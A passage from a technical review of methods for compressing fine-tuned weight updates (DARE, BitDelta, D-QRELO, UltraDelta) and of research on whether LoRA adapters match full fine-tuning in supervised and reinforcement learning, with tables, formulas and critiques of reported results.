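The width of the matrices explains only part of the difference. When contributions have the same sign, the signal grows with their number and the noise only with the square root of that number. The 70B model's matrices are twice as wide, which improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 1.4. Keeping 1 entry in 128 instead of 1 in 32 doubles the noise, which more than cancels that improvement, yet the larger model lost less accuracy.

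For these models, keeping the largest entries was usually worse than keeping a random selection, and the gap widened at high drop rates. *Breaking the Compression Ceiling* (2025) later compared the two methods on WizardMath-13B, which scored 47.3 with its full update, 46.7 with a random 3% of the entries, and 3.1 with the largest 3%. Small entries evidently matter collectively, and a random selection keeps a proportionate share of them.

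Yu and colleagues also dropped 10% of the full fine-tuned weights (base plus update), and WizardMath-13B's score on GSM8K fell from 64.22 to 0.38. They take this as confirmation that fine-tuning unlocks abilities the base model already has rather than introducing new ones. The noise formula gives a simpler explanation. Dropping values adds noise in proportion to their size, and the base weights are much larger than the update, so removing a tenth of them breaks the whole network whether fine-tuning unlocked the ability or created it.

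### Keeping only the signs

BitDelta uses the sign compression described earlier, with the mean absolute value of a matrix's entries as its one scale. Here is a four-entry example:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.004&-0.001\\0.002&-0.003\end{pmatrix} \;\to\; 0.0025\begin{pmatrix}+1&-1\\+1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The mean absolute value is the best single scale because it minimises the sum of squared errors. In this example that sum is a sixth of the matrix's energy (the sum of its squared entries), so the compressed version retains 83% of the energy. For a large matrix whose entries follow a bell curve, it retains 2/π, or 64%. A single output can still be far off. If all the inputs are 1, the first row contributes 0.003 in the original and zero in the compressed version. The method relies on such errors averaging out over thousands of entries.

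Liu and colleagues then tune the scales by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs. They freeze the signs and adjust only the scales, a few hundred numbers in all, until the compressed model's predictions match those of the fine-tuned one. This takes 800 snippets of ordinary web text, each 128 tokens long, and about ten minutes for a 70-billion-weight model. They tested the result on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and MT-Bench, which grades conversations on a scale up to 10:

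| Model | Base, TruthfulQA | Fine-tuned | Signs, mean scale | Signs, tuned scale | Fine-tuned, MT-Bench | Signs, tuned scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B Chat (human feedback) | 38.96 | 45.32 | 41.10 | 44.95 | 6.56 | 6.47 |
| Llama 2-70B Chat (human feedback) | 44.82 | 52.77 | 41.63 | 51.37 | 7.12 | 7.06 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct (SFT) | 42.60 | 55.93 | 51.27 | 55.23 | 6.86 | 6.43 |
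| Vicuna-7B 16k (longer inputs) | 38.96 | 50.38 | 45.58 | 48.75 | 6.06 | 6.24 |

In the 70B row, the model with untuned scales scored lower than its base model on TruthfulQA, and changing only the scales restored most of the gain from fine-tuning. The signs contained enough information, but the untuned scales gave the update the wrong strength in each matrix.

High scores after compression do not always show that the update survived. On GSM8K, the Mistral base model scored 37.76 and its fine-tuned version only 32.75. With untuned scales, the compressed model scored 38.82, apparently because the weakened update left it closer to the base model. Liu and colleagues therefore emphasise tests on which base models do badly.

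The BitDelta paper also compares its method with reducing the finished update to a low rank. A rank-128 update takes up the same space as the signs. After distillation, Llama 2-7B Chat scored 5.85 on MT-Bench with the rank-128 update and 6.47 with BitDelta. On GSM8K, the scores were 11.83 and 20.24. LoRA can still succeed at low rank because training can find a solution that fits within that rank, whereas truncation discards the many weak directions on which the finished update relies.

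### Large updates and how to repair the failures

Yu and colleagues found the clearest failure of DARE when they changed which base model they subtracted. WizardCoder-Python-13B is a fine-tuned version of Code Llama, which is Llama 2 with further training on 500 billion tokens, mostly code. Most entries of the update are below 0.0002 when Code Llama is subtracted from WizardCoder, but many exceed 0.01 when Llama 2 is subtracted instead, because that update also includes everything Code Llama had learned about programming. Dropping just 10% of the entries in this larger update cut the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 63.41 to zero.

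More fine-tuning has a similar effect. In *D-QRELO*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on between 100,000 and 14 million mathematics examples. As the number of examples grew, the mean absolute entry of the update rose from 0.0005 to 0.0021, its entropy (a measure of how varied the entries are) also rose, and existing compression methods performed worse. Most models in the original tests of those methods had means below 0.0008, while the newer models that Li, Song and colleagues examined had means of 0.002 to 0.004.

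They compared several methods on a mathematics model and on a reasoning model that had learned from the worked answers of DeepSeek-R1. AIME is a competition for strong high-school students:

| What the file keeps | Bits per weight | OpenMath2, GSM8K | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 0 | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| Full update | 16 | 88.9 | 45.6 |
| Random entries | 2 | 9.7 | 3.2 |
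| Largest entries | 2 | 45.6 | 18.7 |
| Signs and one scale | 1 | 39.2 | 8.1 |
| Strongest directions | 2 | 69.8 | 21.5 |
| Strongest directions, mixed precision | 2 | 80.5 | 37.8 |
| Signs, plus strongest directions of the error | 2 | 84.8 | 42.3 |

On AIME, the sign update left the reasoning model barely better than its base. This probably understates BitDelta, because its scores are identical to those of the untuned one-bit step inside D-QRELO, so the comparison seems to have omitted the distillation that rescued Llama 2-70B Chat. Two earlier findings also reversed. Keeping the largest entries now worked better than keeping random ones, and at one bit per weight a low-rank version beat the sign update on AIME, scoring 13.6 against 8.1.

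Li, Song and colleagues blame the size of the updates, since doubling every entry doubles the error of both sign and low-rank compression. That can't be the whole explanation, because doubling every entry also doubles the intended change, so the relative error stays the same. If the network responded in proportion to its weights, the compressed model would keep the same share of the improvement. The absolute error must therefore matter because the network responds non-linearly. A hard test may make this worse, because one wrong step can spoil a long solution.

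Their fix, shown in the last row of the table, is to store the signs and scale first, subtract this approximation from the update, and then store the strongest directions of what remains. The two parts take up the same amount of space. Across five models, the combination lost about 6% of the fine-tuned performance on average.

Mixed precision is another fix. *Principled SVD-based Delta Compression via Quantization Error Minimization* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that rounding a direction of the update produces an error proportional to the square of its singular value. Directions with larger singular values therefore need more bits, and an optimisation program can choose how many each direction gets within a fixed total. On AIME 2024, this method improved on Delta-CoMe, the earlier mixed-precision method in the table, by 22.3% for a 7B reasoning model and 26.9% for a 14B one.

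Easy tests can hide these failures. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (2025) reports that Phi-4-reasoning, rebuilt from a sign update, scored 55.46 on a set of science questions, compared with 55.72 for the original, and slightly beat the original on four other multiple-choice tests. Base models already do well on tests of this kind, so these scores are weak evidence that the update preserved the model's reasoning ability. Developers also care about properties that accuracy doesn't measure, such as safety behavior, and other studies from 2025 and 2026 examined how quantising an update affects it.

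For DARE at very high drop rates, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DARE the Extreme*, identify the multiplier 1/(1 − *p*) as a cause of failure, along with large updates. An unchanged average is little comfort, they point out, when one drops the entries only once and has to live with the result. They prove that for *p* above one half, the error in an output is, with probability at least 1 − γ, no larger than

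$$\sqrt{\frac{2p}{1-p}}\;\sqrt{\sum_j c_j^2}\;\sqrt{\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}}$$

In the example with 4,096 equal contributions, this gives a 95% limit of about 1.7 at *p* = 0.99, compared with a signal of 4.1.

Their remedy is a smaller multiplier, which weakens the update but reduces the noise in the same proportion. The best multiplier depends on how consistently the contributions have the same sign. To minimise the expected squared error at *p* = 0.99, it should be about 98 instead of 100 if all the signs are the same, and about 1 if they are random, which amounts to discarding the update. For BERT the best values were about 56 on a test of grammatical judgement and 30 on one of sentiment, so the signs in real updates seem to agree only partly.

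With the standard multiplier, three 7B mathematics models scored zero on GSM8K at a 99% drop rate. A multiplier chosen on a validation set raised their scores to between 20 and 36, still well below their original 55 to 66. On the sentiment test, BERT recovered from 51.0, close to guessing, to 85.6, and to 89.6 when each layer had its own multiplier. BERT scored 90.3 before any entries were dropped.

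Deng and colleagues also made the update easier to compress by adding a training penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights. BERT then scored 89.9 on sentiment with its full update and 88.2 after DARE removed 99% of it. With a stronger penalty, they could remove 99.9% with only a minor drop in performance. Evidently, updates that perform nearly equally well can differ greatly in how well they compress, so a large compressed file may reflect how the model was trained as much as how demanding the task is.

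### The best ratios, counted in bits

Among these papers, the highest compression ratio claimed for a model with billions of weights is 512 to 1, which Jiang and colleagues report for WizardMath-70B. Much of it comes from incomplete counting. They first drop 31 of every 32 entries at random and round the rest to 4 bits, which makes the update 128 times smaller. They then sort the remaining entries by value into eight groups. Each group contains only two possible values, so an entry needs 1 bit within its group, and they count this as another factor of four. But reconstructing the update also requires storing which group each entry belongs to, which takes the 3 bits they left out.

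The model scores 79.90 at 128, 256 and 512 to 1, which confirms that nothing changed. With 16 groups, each entry would need no bits, and the results table shows a dash instead of a ratio. When Jiang and colleagues actually rounded the entries to 1 bit, without groups, the score was zero. Fairer ratios are therefore 128 to 1 for the 70B model and 32 to 1 for WizardMath-7B, whose advertised ratio is 128 to 1.

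*Breaking the Compression Ceiling* presents a method called UltraDelta, which also combines dropping and rounding. It rounds the entries to 16 levels and keeps the same proportion of the entries at each level, so the distribution of values hardly changes. It keeps more entries in layers where they vary more. It also uses a smaller multiplier than DARE's for updates whose singular values have a large sum. Keeping 5% of the entries at 4 bits each makes the update of a 7B model 80 times smaller. The compression ratio is 133 for 13B models and 800 for T5-base, a much older model with about 220 million weights.

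At 80-to-1 compression, three 7B models for mathematics, code and chat averaged 45.57, slightly above the 45.37 of the uncompressed versions. The paper suggests that compression may act as regularisation. The evidence for an improvement is thin, because the code model's gain of 2.4 points on HumanEval amounts to about four of the 164 problems, and the mathematics model lost 2.8 points on GSM8K. Still, an update with 0.2 bits per weight did about as well as the original. For T5-base, the kept values take up only about 4.4 million bits per task, although those tasks are classification.

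At one bit per weight, a different way of encoding the update can also make distillation unnecessary. In *Seeing Delta Parameters as JPEG Images*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) cut each update matrix into square patches and apply the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG uses to split an image into smooth and fine patterns. They store the half of the patches with the largest entries at 2 bits per entry and drop the rest. Over four recent models the average score was 57.7, compared with 57.4 for the uncompressed models, 57.1 for BitDelta without distillation, and 47.2 for the base models. This success is a little odd, because JPEG relies on neighbouring pixels being similar, and neighbouring weights generally aren't. The transform may help mainly by spreading each rounding error over a whole patch.

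The next table converts the main formats to bits for a model with 7 billion weights. If the positions of the surviving entries come from a random generator, a receiver with the same seed can reproduce them. The last column gives the least extra space they would need otherwise:

| Format | Bits per weight | Gigabits | Positions without a shared seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full update, 16 bits | 16 | 112 | – |
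| Signs plus low-rank error | 2 | 14 | – |
| 10% of entries, 16 bits | 1.6 | 11.2 | 3.3 |
| Signs and scales | 1 | 7 | – |
| 12.5% of entries, 4 bits | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 5% of entries, 4 bits | 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% of entries, 16 bits | 0.16 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

Dropping 90% of the entries leaves a larger file than keeping the sign of every entry. The bottom row has the smallest size, but plain DARE fails at that setting for 7B models. Actual files are somewhat larger than the sizes listed. BitDelta's file for a Llama 2-7B model takes up 1.24 gigabytes, or 9.9 gigabits, because it leaves the tables that convert between tokens and numbers uncompressed.

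In the sparse formats, positions can take up more space than values. UltraDelta's ratio of 80 counts only the values. Its selection within each level may depend on the values. If so, a seed could not reproduce the positions, and storing them would reduce the ratio to about 33.

The best methods compress updates to reasoning models much less. D-QRELO uses 2 bits per weight, ten times as much as UltraDelta uses on older 7B models, and the compressed model still scores 3 points lower on AIME. These reasoning models were trained by supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions, so the results don't describe updates from reinforcement learning.

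### Little information or tolerance of noise

A gigabit is a lot of information for a change in behavior, but it is less than 1% of the full update. This could mean that fine-tuning adds little information and most of the update is unnecessary. It could also mean that networks tolerate a lot of random disturbance to their weights, whatever those weights contain.

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*, provide the best evidence for tolerance. They treat every compression method as an edit *E* to the fine-tuned weights *W* and estimate the resulting change in loss by moving from the original weights to the edited ones in *C* small steps:

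$$\Delta L \approx \frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=0}^{C-1}\left\langle \nabla L\!\left(W+\tfrac{k}{C}E\right),\,E\right\rangle$$

DARE randomly raises some entries and lowers others, so the products of these changes and the loss gradient, ∇*L*, should cancel, leaving the loss about the same. BitDelta's changes are not random in this way, and its estimated loss on GSM8K rose slightly, in line with its lower scores.

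If this account is right, individual entries matter little as long as the edits don't line up with the slope. Tang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with GSM8K. When they multiplied a random share of the update's entries by a factor and rescaled the others to compensate, accuracy stayed at 75 to 76%. When they halved every negative entry and enlarged the positive ones, accuracy was still 74%. But it fell to 0% when they grouped the entries by the sign of the product of entry and slope, then halved one group and enlarged the other. Multiplying that group by 0.9 instead of halving it still cut accuracy to 27%.

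Reversing the sign of some entries also often left performance close to the original, as long as the other entries compensated. In BitDelta, replacing the common scale with random magnitudes that had the same average made little difference, but changing the average quickly hurt performance. Tang and colleagues conclude that the update works through the collective behavior of its entries.

Their argument that DARE leaves the loss unchanged assumes that the slopes don't depend on which entries DARE happened to drop. This holds only for small edits, because the slope changes along the way. Adding the curvature of the loss gives an expected increase of approximately

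$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i h_i\,\Delta_i^2$$

where Δᵢ is entry *i* of the update and *h*ᵢ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards when that weight changes. The expression covers both of DARE's failures, since it grows when *p* approaches 1 and when the update is large. It also grows with the curvature, which is a property of the network and the test, and has nothing to do with how much the update contains.

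At *p* = 0.9, DARE leaves the weights three times as far from the fine-tuned weights as the base model's weights are, yet the edited model behaves like the fine-tuned one. Distance between weights is therefore a poor guide to behavior. The update is also redundant, since a different random seed keeps a different tenth of the entries and that tenth works too.

Tolerance is still compatible with low information content, and it makes short descriptions possible. If a huge number of different updates produce the same behavior, the sender can choose the one with the shortest description. DARE's descriptions are longer than they need to be, because it stores each surviving entry at 16 bits even though the network tolerates noise several times the size of the update.

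A standard formula from information theory suggests that updates might be compressed further. If the entries follow a bell curve and the network tolerates bell-curve noise as well as it tolerates DARE's, a sufficiently noisy copy of the update contains only ½ log₂(1/*p*) bits per weight. At *p* = 0.9 that is 0.08 bits, or about half a gigabit for 7 billion weights, while DARE uses 11.2 gigabits. None of these papers builds such a code. In 2026 researchers instead compressed trained adapters and measured how small a file could become before the model lost the behavior.

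The file sizes are therefore valid upper limits on either reading, but they are loose, and these experiments provide no lower limit. The best evidence of real content is that updates became harder to compress as Li, Song and colleagues added training data. This evidence is ambiguous because more training also made the updates larger, and Deng and colleagues showed that penalizing an update's size makes it far easier to compress with little loss in performance. Separating the two effects would require training on increasing amounts of data while holding the size of the update fixed, which neither group did.

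## 2024 to 2025: whether low-rank adapters equal full fine-tuning

A trained LoRA adapter completely describes what its training added to the model. Its size is a fair upper limit on how much full fine-tuning needs to add only if the adapter learns as well as full fine-tuning does. Hu and colleagues found that it does when the model is trained to produce labels, database queries or short summaries. From 2024, other researchers repeated the comparison on harder material and reached conclusions that look contradictory, partly because they can mean different things by "equal". It can mean that the adapter reaches the same loss on the fine-tuning task, arrives at similar weights, or leaves the model behaving the same way on everything else. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

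### Learning less and forgetting less

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on code and mathematics, starting from Llama-2-7B each time. For each subject, they tried both continued pretraining and instruction fine-tuning. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, either Python files or web pages containing mathematics. Instruction fine-tuning used questions with answers, 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics, for up to 16 passes. The LoRA adapters covered every weight matrix in each layer. The researchers searched for the best learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, separately for each method.

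They tested the models on HumanEval for code and GSM8K for mathematics. The scores, in per cent, are the best of each run for full fine-tuning and rank 256, and those after four passes through the data for the lower ranks:

| Training data | Full fine-tuning | Rank 256 | Rank 64 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3 | 22.4 | – | – |
| Mathematics, raw text | 29.3 | 20.3 | – | – |
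| Code, questions and answers | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.7 | 35.8 |
| Mathematics, questions and answers | 64.2 | 63.4 | 62.4 | – |

On raw text, full fine-tuning clearly outperformed the adapters, and its advantage grew with the amount of data. The rank-256 adapter needed 20 billion tokens of code to do about as well as full fine-tuning did after 4 billion. On questions and answers, rank 256 was enough to match full fine-tuning, and for mathematics rank 64 came close. Biderman and colleagues suggest that mathematics problems written in English are closer to the pretraining data than code is, so the model has less to learn. On Tülu-v2-mix, a broad mixture of conversations and other tasks, even lower ranks matched full fine-tuning.

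Adapters also did less damage to the model's other abilities. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 54.5 on three tests of common sense and school science, while the model with a rank-256 adapter averaged 61.7. After training on mathematics, the difference was under one point. On code questions, the rank-256 adapter learned as much as full fine-tuning and still forgot less, so learning less doesn't explain the difference there. On mathematics questions, full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

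Biderman and colleagues measured the rank of the weight updates from full fine-tuning to see why LoRA fell behind at low ranks. For continued pretraining on code, they counted the directions needed to capture 90% of an update's energy. After only 250 million tokens, the count was 10 to 100 times the usual rank of a LoRA adapter, and it rose with further training. It was higher in the feed-forward (MLP) matrices, which process each token separately, than in the attention matrices.

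This shows that full fine-tuning doesn't find low-rank updates, but such updates might still work. The researchers acknowledge this and add that reconstructing a matrix may take a higher rank than doing the task. They also found that adding a little random noise to a weight matrix produces a similar spread of singular values. Some of the measured rank may therefore be noise, as in Altaf's comparison of updates with random matrices.

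### Equal scores with different weights

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-Base on six classification tasks, on which LoRA and full fine-tuning reached equivalent accuracy. LoRA still caused less forgetting, as measured by the model's loss on a sample of its pretraining text.

The weights, however, differed in a way that is easy to detect. Shuttleworth and colleagues took the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning. They then compared each of the ten strongest directions in the new matrix with every direction in the old one. They call a new direction *y*ⱼ an intruder dimension if it resembles none of the old directions *x*ᵢ:

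$$\max_i \cos(y_j, x_i) < \epsilon$$

The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, and ε is a chosen threshold. A vector can have a small cosine with every old direction, even though the old directions together span the whole space. For example, a vector spread evenly over 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 1/64 with each.

Full fine-tuning almost never produced intruders, even with thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. It made small changes to the directions that were already strong. In Llama-2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues had trained, LoRA produced intruders at ranks up to at least 256, but a mathematics adapter of rank 2,048, which is close to an unrestricted update, had none.

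The number of intruders closely tracked forgetting. Across RoBERTa runs with different learning rates and lengths, the rank correlation between the two was 0.97, while intruders had no significant relation to accuracy on the task. To test for a causal link, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest intruder in each finished matrix:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma\, u v^{\top}$$

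*W*₀ is the pretrained matrix, σ is the intruder's singular value, *u* and *v* are its column and row, and λ is the share of the intruder that remains. In a rank-256 adapter for mathematics, setting λ = 0.3 reduced forgetting by a third and lowered accuracy on the task by 0.1%. Weakening a pretrained direction of similar strength made forgetting worse, so intruders cause part of the forgetting.

A little oddly, LoRA introduces harmful intruder directions but still forgets less overall. Presumably full fine-tuning causes forgetting through many small changes, while LoRA causes most of its forgetting through a few large ones. LoRA's advantage depends on the training settings. At high learning rates, it produced many intruders and forgot more than full fine-tuning. It also did worse when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained a model on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights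 before starting the next. Intruders accumulated, and the model forgot its earlier tasks faster than a fully fine-tuned one, especially at low ranks.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, explain why only LoRA has the problem. A new direction stands out from a matrix only if it is strong enough compared with the singular values already there. For each matrix they compute a critical strength θ̄ from the pretrained weights alone and divide it by the strength of the adapter's top direction:

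$$s^* = \frac{\bar\theta}{\gamma\,\sigma_1(BA)}$$

If *s*\* is below 1, the adapter as trained should already contain an intruder. Full fine-tuning spreads its update over so many directions that none gets near the threshold. Dividing the same energy evenly among 1,000 directions, rather than concentrating it in one, makes the largest singular value about 32 times smaller.

The formula predicted the threshold to within a factor of two in 82% of 9,840 layer measurements, but assigning every layer the adapter's median measured threshold does equally well. Stronger evidence is that, given one layer with intruders and one without from the same adapter, the formula ranks them correctly about 89% of the time. At rank 256, intruders appeared in none of the layers in OLMo-2, 8 to 17% of those in Qwen and Llama, and 91% of those in Mistral. A rule that keeps layers below their thresholds cut forgetting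 by 62% in the most fragile model without hurting task performance, so intruders are a common by-product of LoRA that training can partly avoid.

### When the loss is equal

*LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman and Thinking Machines published in September 2025, is the best-known argument that LoRA equals full fine-tuning. The paper limits this claim to the smaller datasets typical of post-training, because LoRA falls behind on datasets as large as those of pretraining. The experiments used Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, ranks from 1 to 512, and one pass through either Tulu3 (instructions and answers) or part of OpenThoughts3 (worked reasoning). Each condition had its own learning-rate search. The experiments measured log loss, which is the codelength of the answers and gives smoother results than test scores.

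High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning had nearly the same loss curve, with loss falling in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Lower-rank adapters followed this curve at first but then learned more slowly, and the slowdown came later at higher ranks. The interpretation is that an adapter keeps pace with full fine-tuning until it runs out of capacity.

LoRA matched full fine-tuning only under several conditions, and the learning rate may explain many earlier failures. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning, so a comparison that uses one rate for both methods puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. A fit to 14 models gave a factor of 9.8, and for very short runs the factor seemed closer to 15. Nobody has a good explanation for this. A simple theoretical argument predicts a factor equal to the model's width divided by 2α, which is 64 for a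 width of 4,096 and α = 32.

The best rate hardly depended on rank, changing by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. The factor 1/*r* in LoRA partly explains this. One can write the scaled adapter as an average of *r* column-times-row products:

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}BA = \alpha\cdot\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i a_i^{\top}$$

All the products start from the same random distribution, so the first training step changes each by the same expected amount. The expected change in their average therefore doesn't depend on how many there are.

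The results also depended on which matrices were adapted. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention matrices, and many users copied them. Thinking Machines found that adapters on attention alone did clearly worse than adapters on the MLP matrices alone, and added nothing when combined with them. The number of parameters doesn't explain this, because attention adapters of rank 256 did worse than MLP adapters of rank 128, with about 250 million parameters each. The linear picture of Malladi and colleagues, in which learning depends on how similar the gradients of different examples are, may explain it. Most of that similarity comes from the MLP matrices because they contain most of the weights, so an adapter that leaves them out would learn differently from full fine-tuning.

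Large batches, which average more examples into each training step, also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, LoRA's loss rose further above that of full fine-tuning as the batch grew, and a higher rank didn't help. The likely cause is that training two matrices whose product forms the update is a different optimisation problem from training the update directly. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, so the difference may matter little in practice.

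These results conflict less with those of Biderman and colleagues than the titles suggest. Both groups found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on instruction data at high ranks, falls behind on very large datasets, and works best with a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Adapter capacity may explain some of the remaining differences, according to a rough calculation with figures that Thinking Machines quote. Networks can store about 2 bits per parameter after very long training, and memorising a typical dataset takes about 1 bit per token. An adapter on an 8-billion-weight model has about 3 million parameters per unit of rank, enough to store about 6 million bits. Twenty billion tokens would then need a rank of over 3,000, far above the 256 that Biderman and colleagues tried. The 73 million tokens of code questions would need only rank 12, yet their rank-64 adapter scored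 8 points below full fine-tuning. Either adapters store much less than 2 bits per parameter in a few passes, which researchers did not measure until 2026, or something other than storage capacity limited the rank-64 adapter.

### Lower loss and worse behavior

Equal loss is a weaker result than it sounds, because even on the task itself two models with the same loss can behave differently. Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, taught models to follow flowcharts in conversation, such as booking a trip by gathering preferences, offering destinations and confirming the choice. The training data were synthetic dialogues that never mention the flowchart. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then played the customer and also graded how well the trained model had carried out the procedure, from 1 to 5:

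| Procedure | Model | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking, 14 steps | 3B | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Video-call support, 14 steps | 8B | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| Insurance claims, 55 steps | 8B | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |

On travel booking, the rank-32 adapter had the lower loss on held-out dialogues, 0.81 against 0.89 for full fine-tuning. The adapted models finished nearly every conversation but skipped steps or ended too early. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens in a polite dialogue have nothing to do with the procedure. If a model takes the wrong branch at five points in a 1,000-token conversation, and each mistake adds 4 bits to the total loss, the average rises by only 0.02 bits per token, which slightly better imitation of the wording can easily offset.

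Dennis and colleagues conclude that procedures need high-rank updates. Their evidence is that the 128 strongest directions of the updates from full fine-tuning hold only 43 to 51% of the energy, and they argue that no rank-128 adapter could capture more. That limit applies to copying those particular updates, but an adapter could learn a different update that does the same job. Biderman and colleagues expressed the same reservation about their own rank measurements.

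The behavioral gap is better evidence, though training settings may account for part of it. The adapters were trained at a single learning rate, ten times that of full fine-tuning. On travel booking, the rank-32 adapter's held-out loss rose after the third pass through fewer than 2,000 dialogues. Dennis and colleagues infer that other settings would not have helped, but an adapter that overfits at one learning rate may do better at a lower one. A second grader, GPT-4.1, also scored full fine-tuning higher everywhere, but the difference on travel booking was smaller because it gave the adapters between 3.10 and 3.69, compared with the first grader's 2.10 to 2.54.

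Thinking Machines also later found that LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 13% after large-scale supervised training, according to *SRPO* (2026). That paper introduces a training method in which a model learns from its own reflections. With this method, a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition, a difference of about half a problem out of 30.

### Reinforcement learning at rank 1

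In reinforcement learning, rank hardly mattered. Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, with correctness as the reward. Even at rank 1, adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, to within the noise of such runs. Thinking Machines avoided Qwen models here because their pretraining data included material that improves mathematical performance, which makes it harder to see what reinforcement learning adds.

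A larger run trained Qwen3-8B on the harder DeepMath problems. With the best learning rate for each, adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning improved at almost the same rate, and they performed similarly on AIME problems that were not in the training data. The answers also grew longer in the same way, as the models learned to check their work and go back when an approach failed.

Thinking Machines had expected this because reinforcement learning supplies little information per token. Supervised training provides a target for every token, but reinforcement learning gives one score to a sampled answer of several thousand tokens. At one bit per score, the run on MATH supplies at most the 320,000 bits estimated earlier, and even a rank-1 adapter should have plenty of capacity for that. By the same reasoning, they predict that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero,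 a much larger reasoning model. That training took 10,400 steps, each with 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of 5.3 million scores.

At 16 bits per parameter, the rank-1 adapter has 150 bits of weight storage per score. For comparison, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 has about 3 bits per token of pretraining data.

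### What one bit per answer limits

The formal version of the argument starts from how a scored answer changes the weights. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the contribution of one answer is

$$G = S\cdot \text{Adv}$$

*S* is the gradient of the answer's log-probability, a list with one entry per trainable weight. Adv, the advantage, is a single number that measures how much better the answer scored than the average. The reward function *R*, which determines which answers are right, affects *G* only through the advantage. Therefore

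$$I(G;R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\text{Adv})$$

The left side is the number of bits of information about *R* that the update contains, given everything that happened earlier in training. The right side is the entropy of the advantage, which is at most log₂ *B* bits if the advantage can take *B* values. A right-or-wrong score gives at most 1 bit, and a score with eight levels gives at most 3. Thinking Machines note that other kinds of reinforcement learning could extract more, for example by training the model to predict what it observes.

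A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit on average, and training rarely reaches that maximum because the model would have to be right exactly half the time. The average is 0.47 bits at a success rate of one in ten, 0.08 at one in a hundred, and zero if the model always or never succeeds. A single success with a one-in-a-million chance carries 20 bits, but the average over all attempts, including failures, is only about 0.00002 bits.

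Reinforcement learning can provide far less information per guess than supervised learning provides per example. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes 60 small training runs in which a model had to memorise a random value, and reports that the results fit the theory. With 1,024 possible values, one supervised example supplies all 10 bits. A learner told only "right" or "wrong" needs about 512 guesses on average, even if it never repeats one, so it gains about 0.02 bits per guess.

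Scores for the same problem also overlap in the information they carry. If 32 answers to a mathematics problem contain five different final results, the scores can show only which of the five is right, or that none is. Distinguishing these six possibilities takes at most 2.6 bits, so 10,000 such problems supply at most 26,000 bits, not the 320,000 that one bit per score would give. Returning to a problem later adds only information that the earlier scores didn't provide, and the total can't exceed the information in the answer key, however long training runs.

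All this strengthens the claim that rewards provide little information, but the bound covers only information about the reward, and an update contains much more. *S* also depends on which tokens the model sampled. If sampling one answer involves 500 bits of random choices, 320,000 answers involve 160 million bits, 500 times the limit for the scores. Batch order and rounding errors add more randomness. Averaging many answers cancels some of this noise, but the rest stays in the weights. A receiver without the random seeds would need the bits that describe this remaining noise to rebuild the exact update, even though they have nothing to do with mathematics.

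The argument therefore shows only that the rewards carry too little information to fill a rank-1 adapter. It doesn't imply that training will find a good solution within that rank, or that full fine-tuning produces a small or low-rank update in reinforcement learning. It also gives no reason to expect an adapter and full fine-tuning to behave the same outside the training task. The rewards depend only on whether the answers are right, so sampling noise can change tone, length or willingness to refuse, and those changes may differ between the two methods. Thinking Machines compared the methods on mathematics, so its results don't show whether one causes more forgetting than the other.

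Counting bits per token is also a poor guide to how fast a model learns. By that count, reinforcement learning should be thousands of times less efficient than supervised learning. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that supervised training on the same sampled answers, where every token supplies a target, doesn't bring gains of that size. One plausible reason is that most of those targets specify wording the model could already produce.

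### Replications and objections in reinforcement learning

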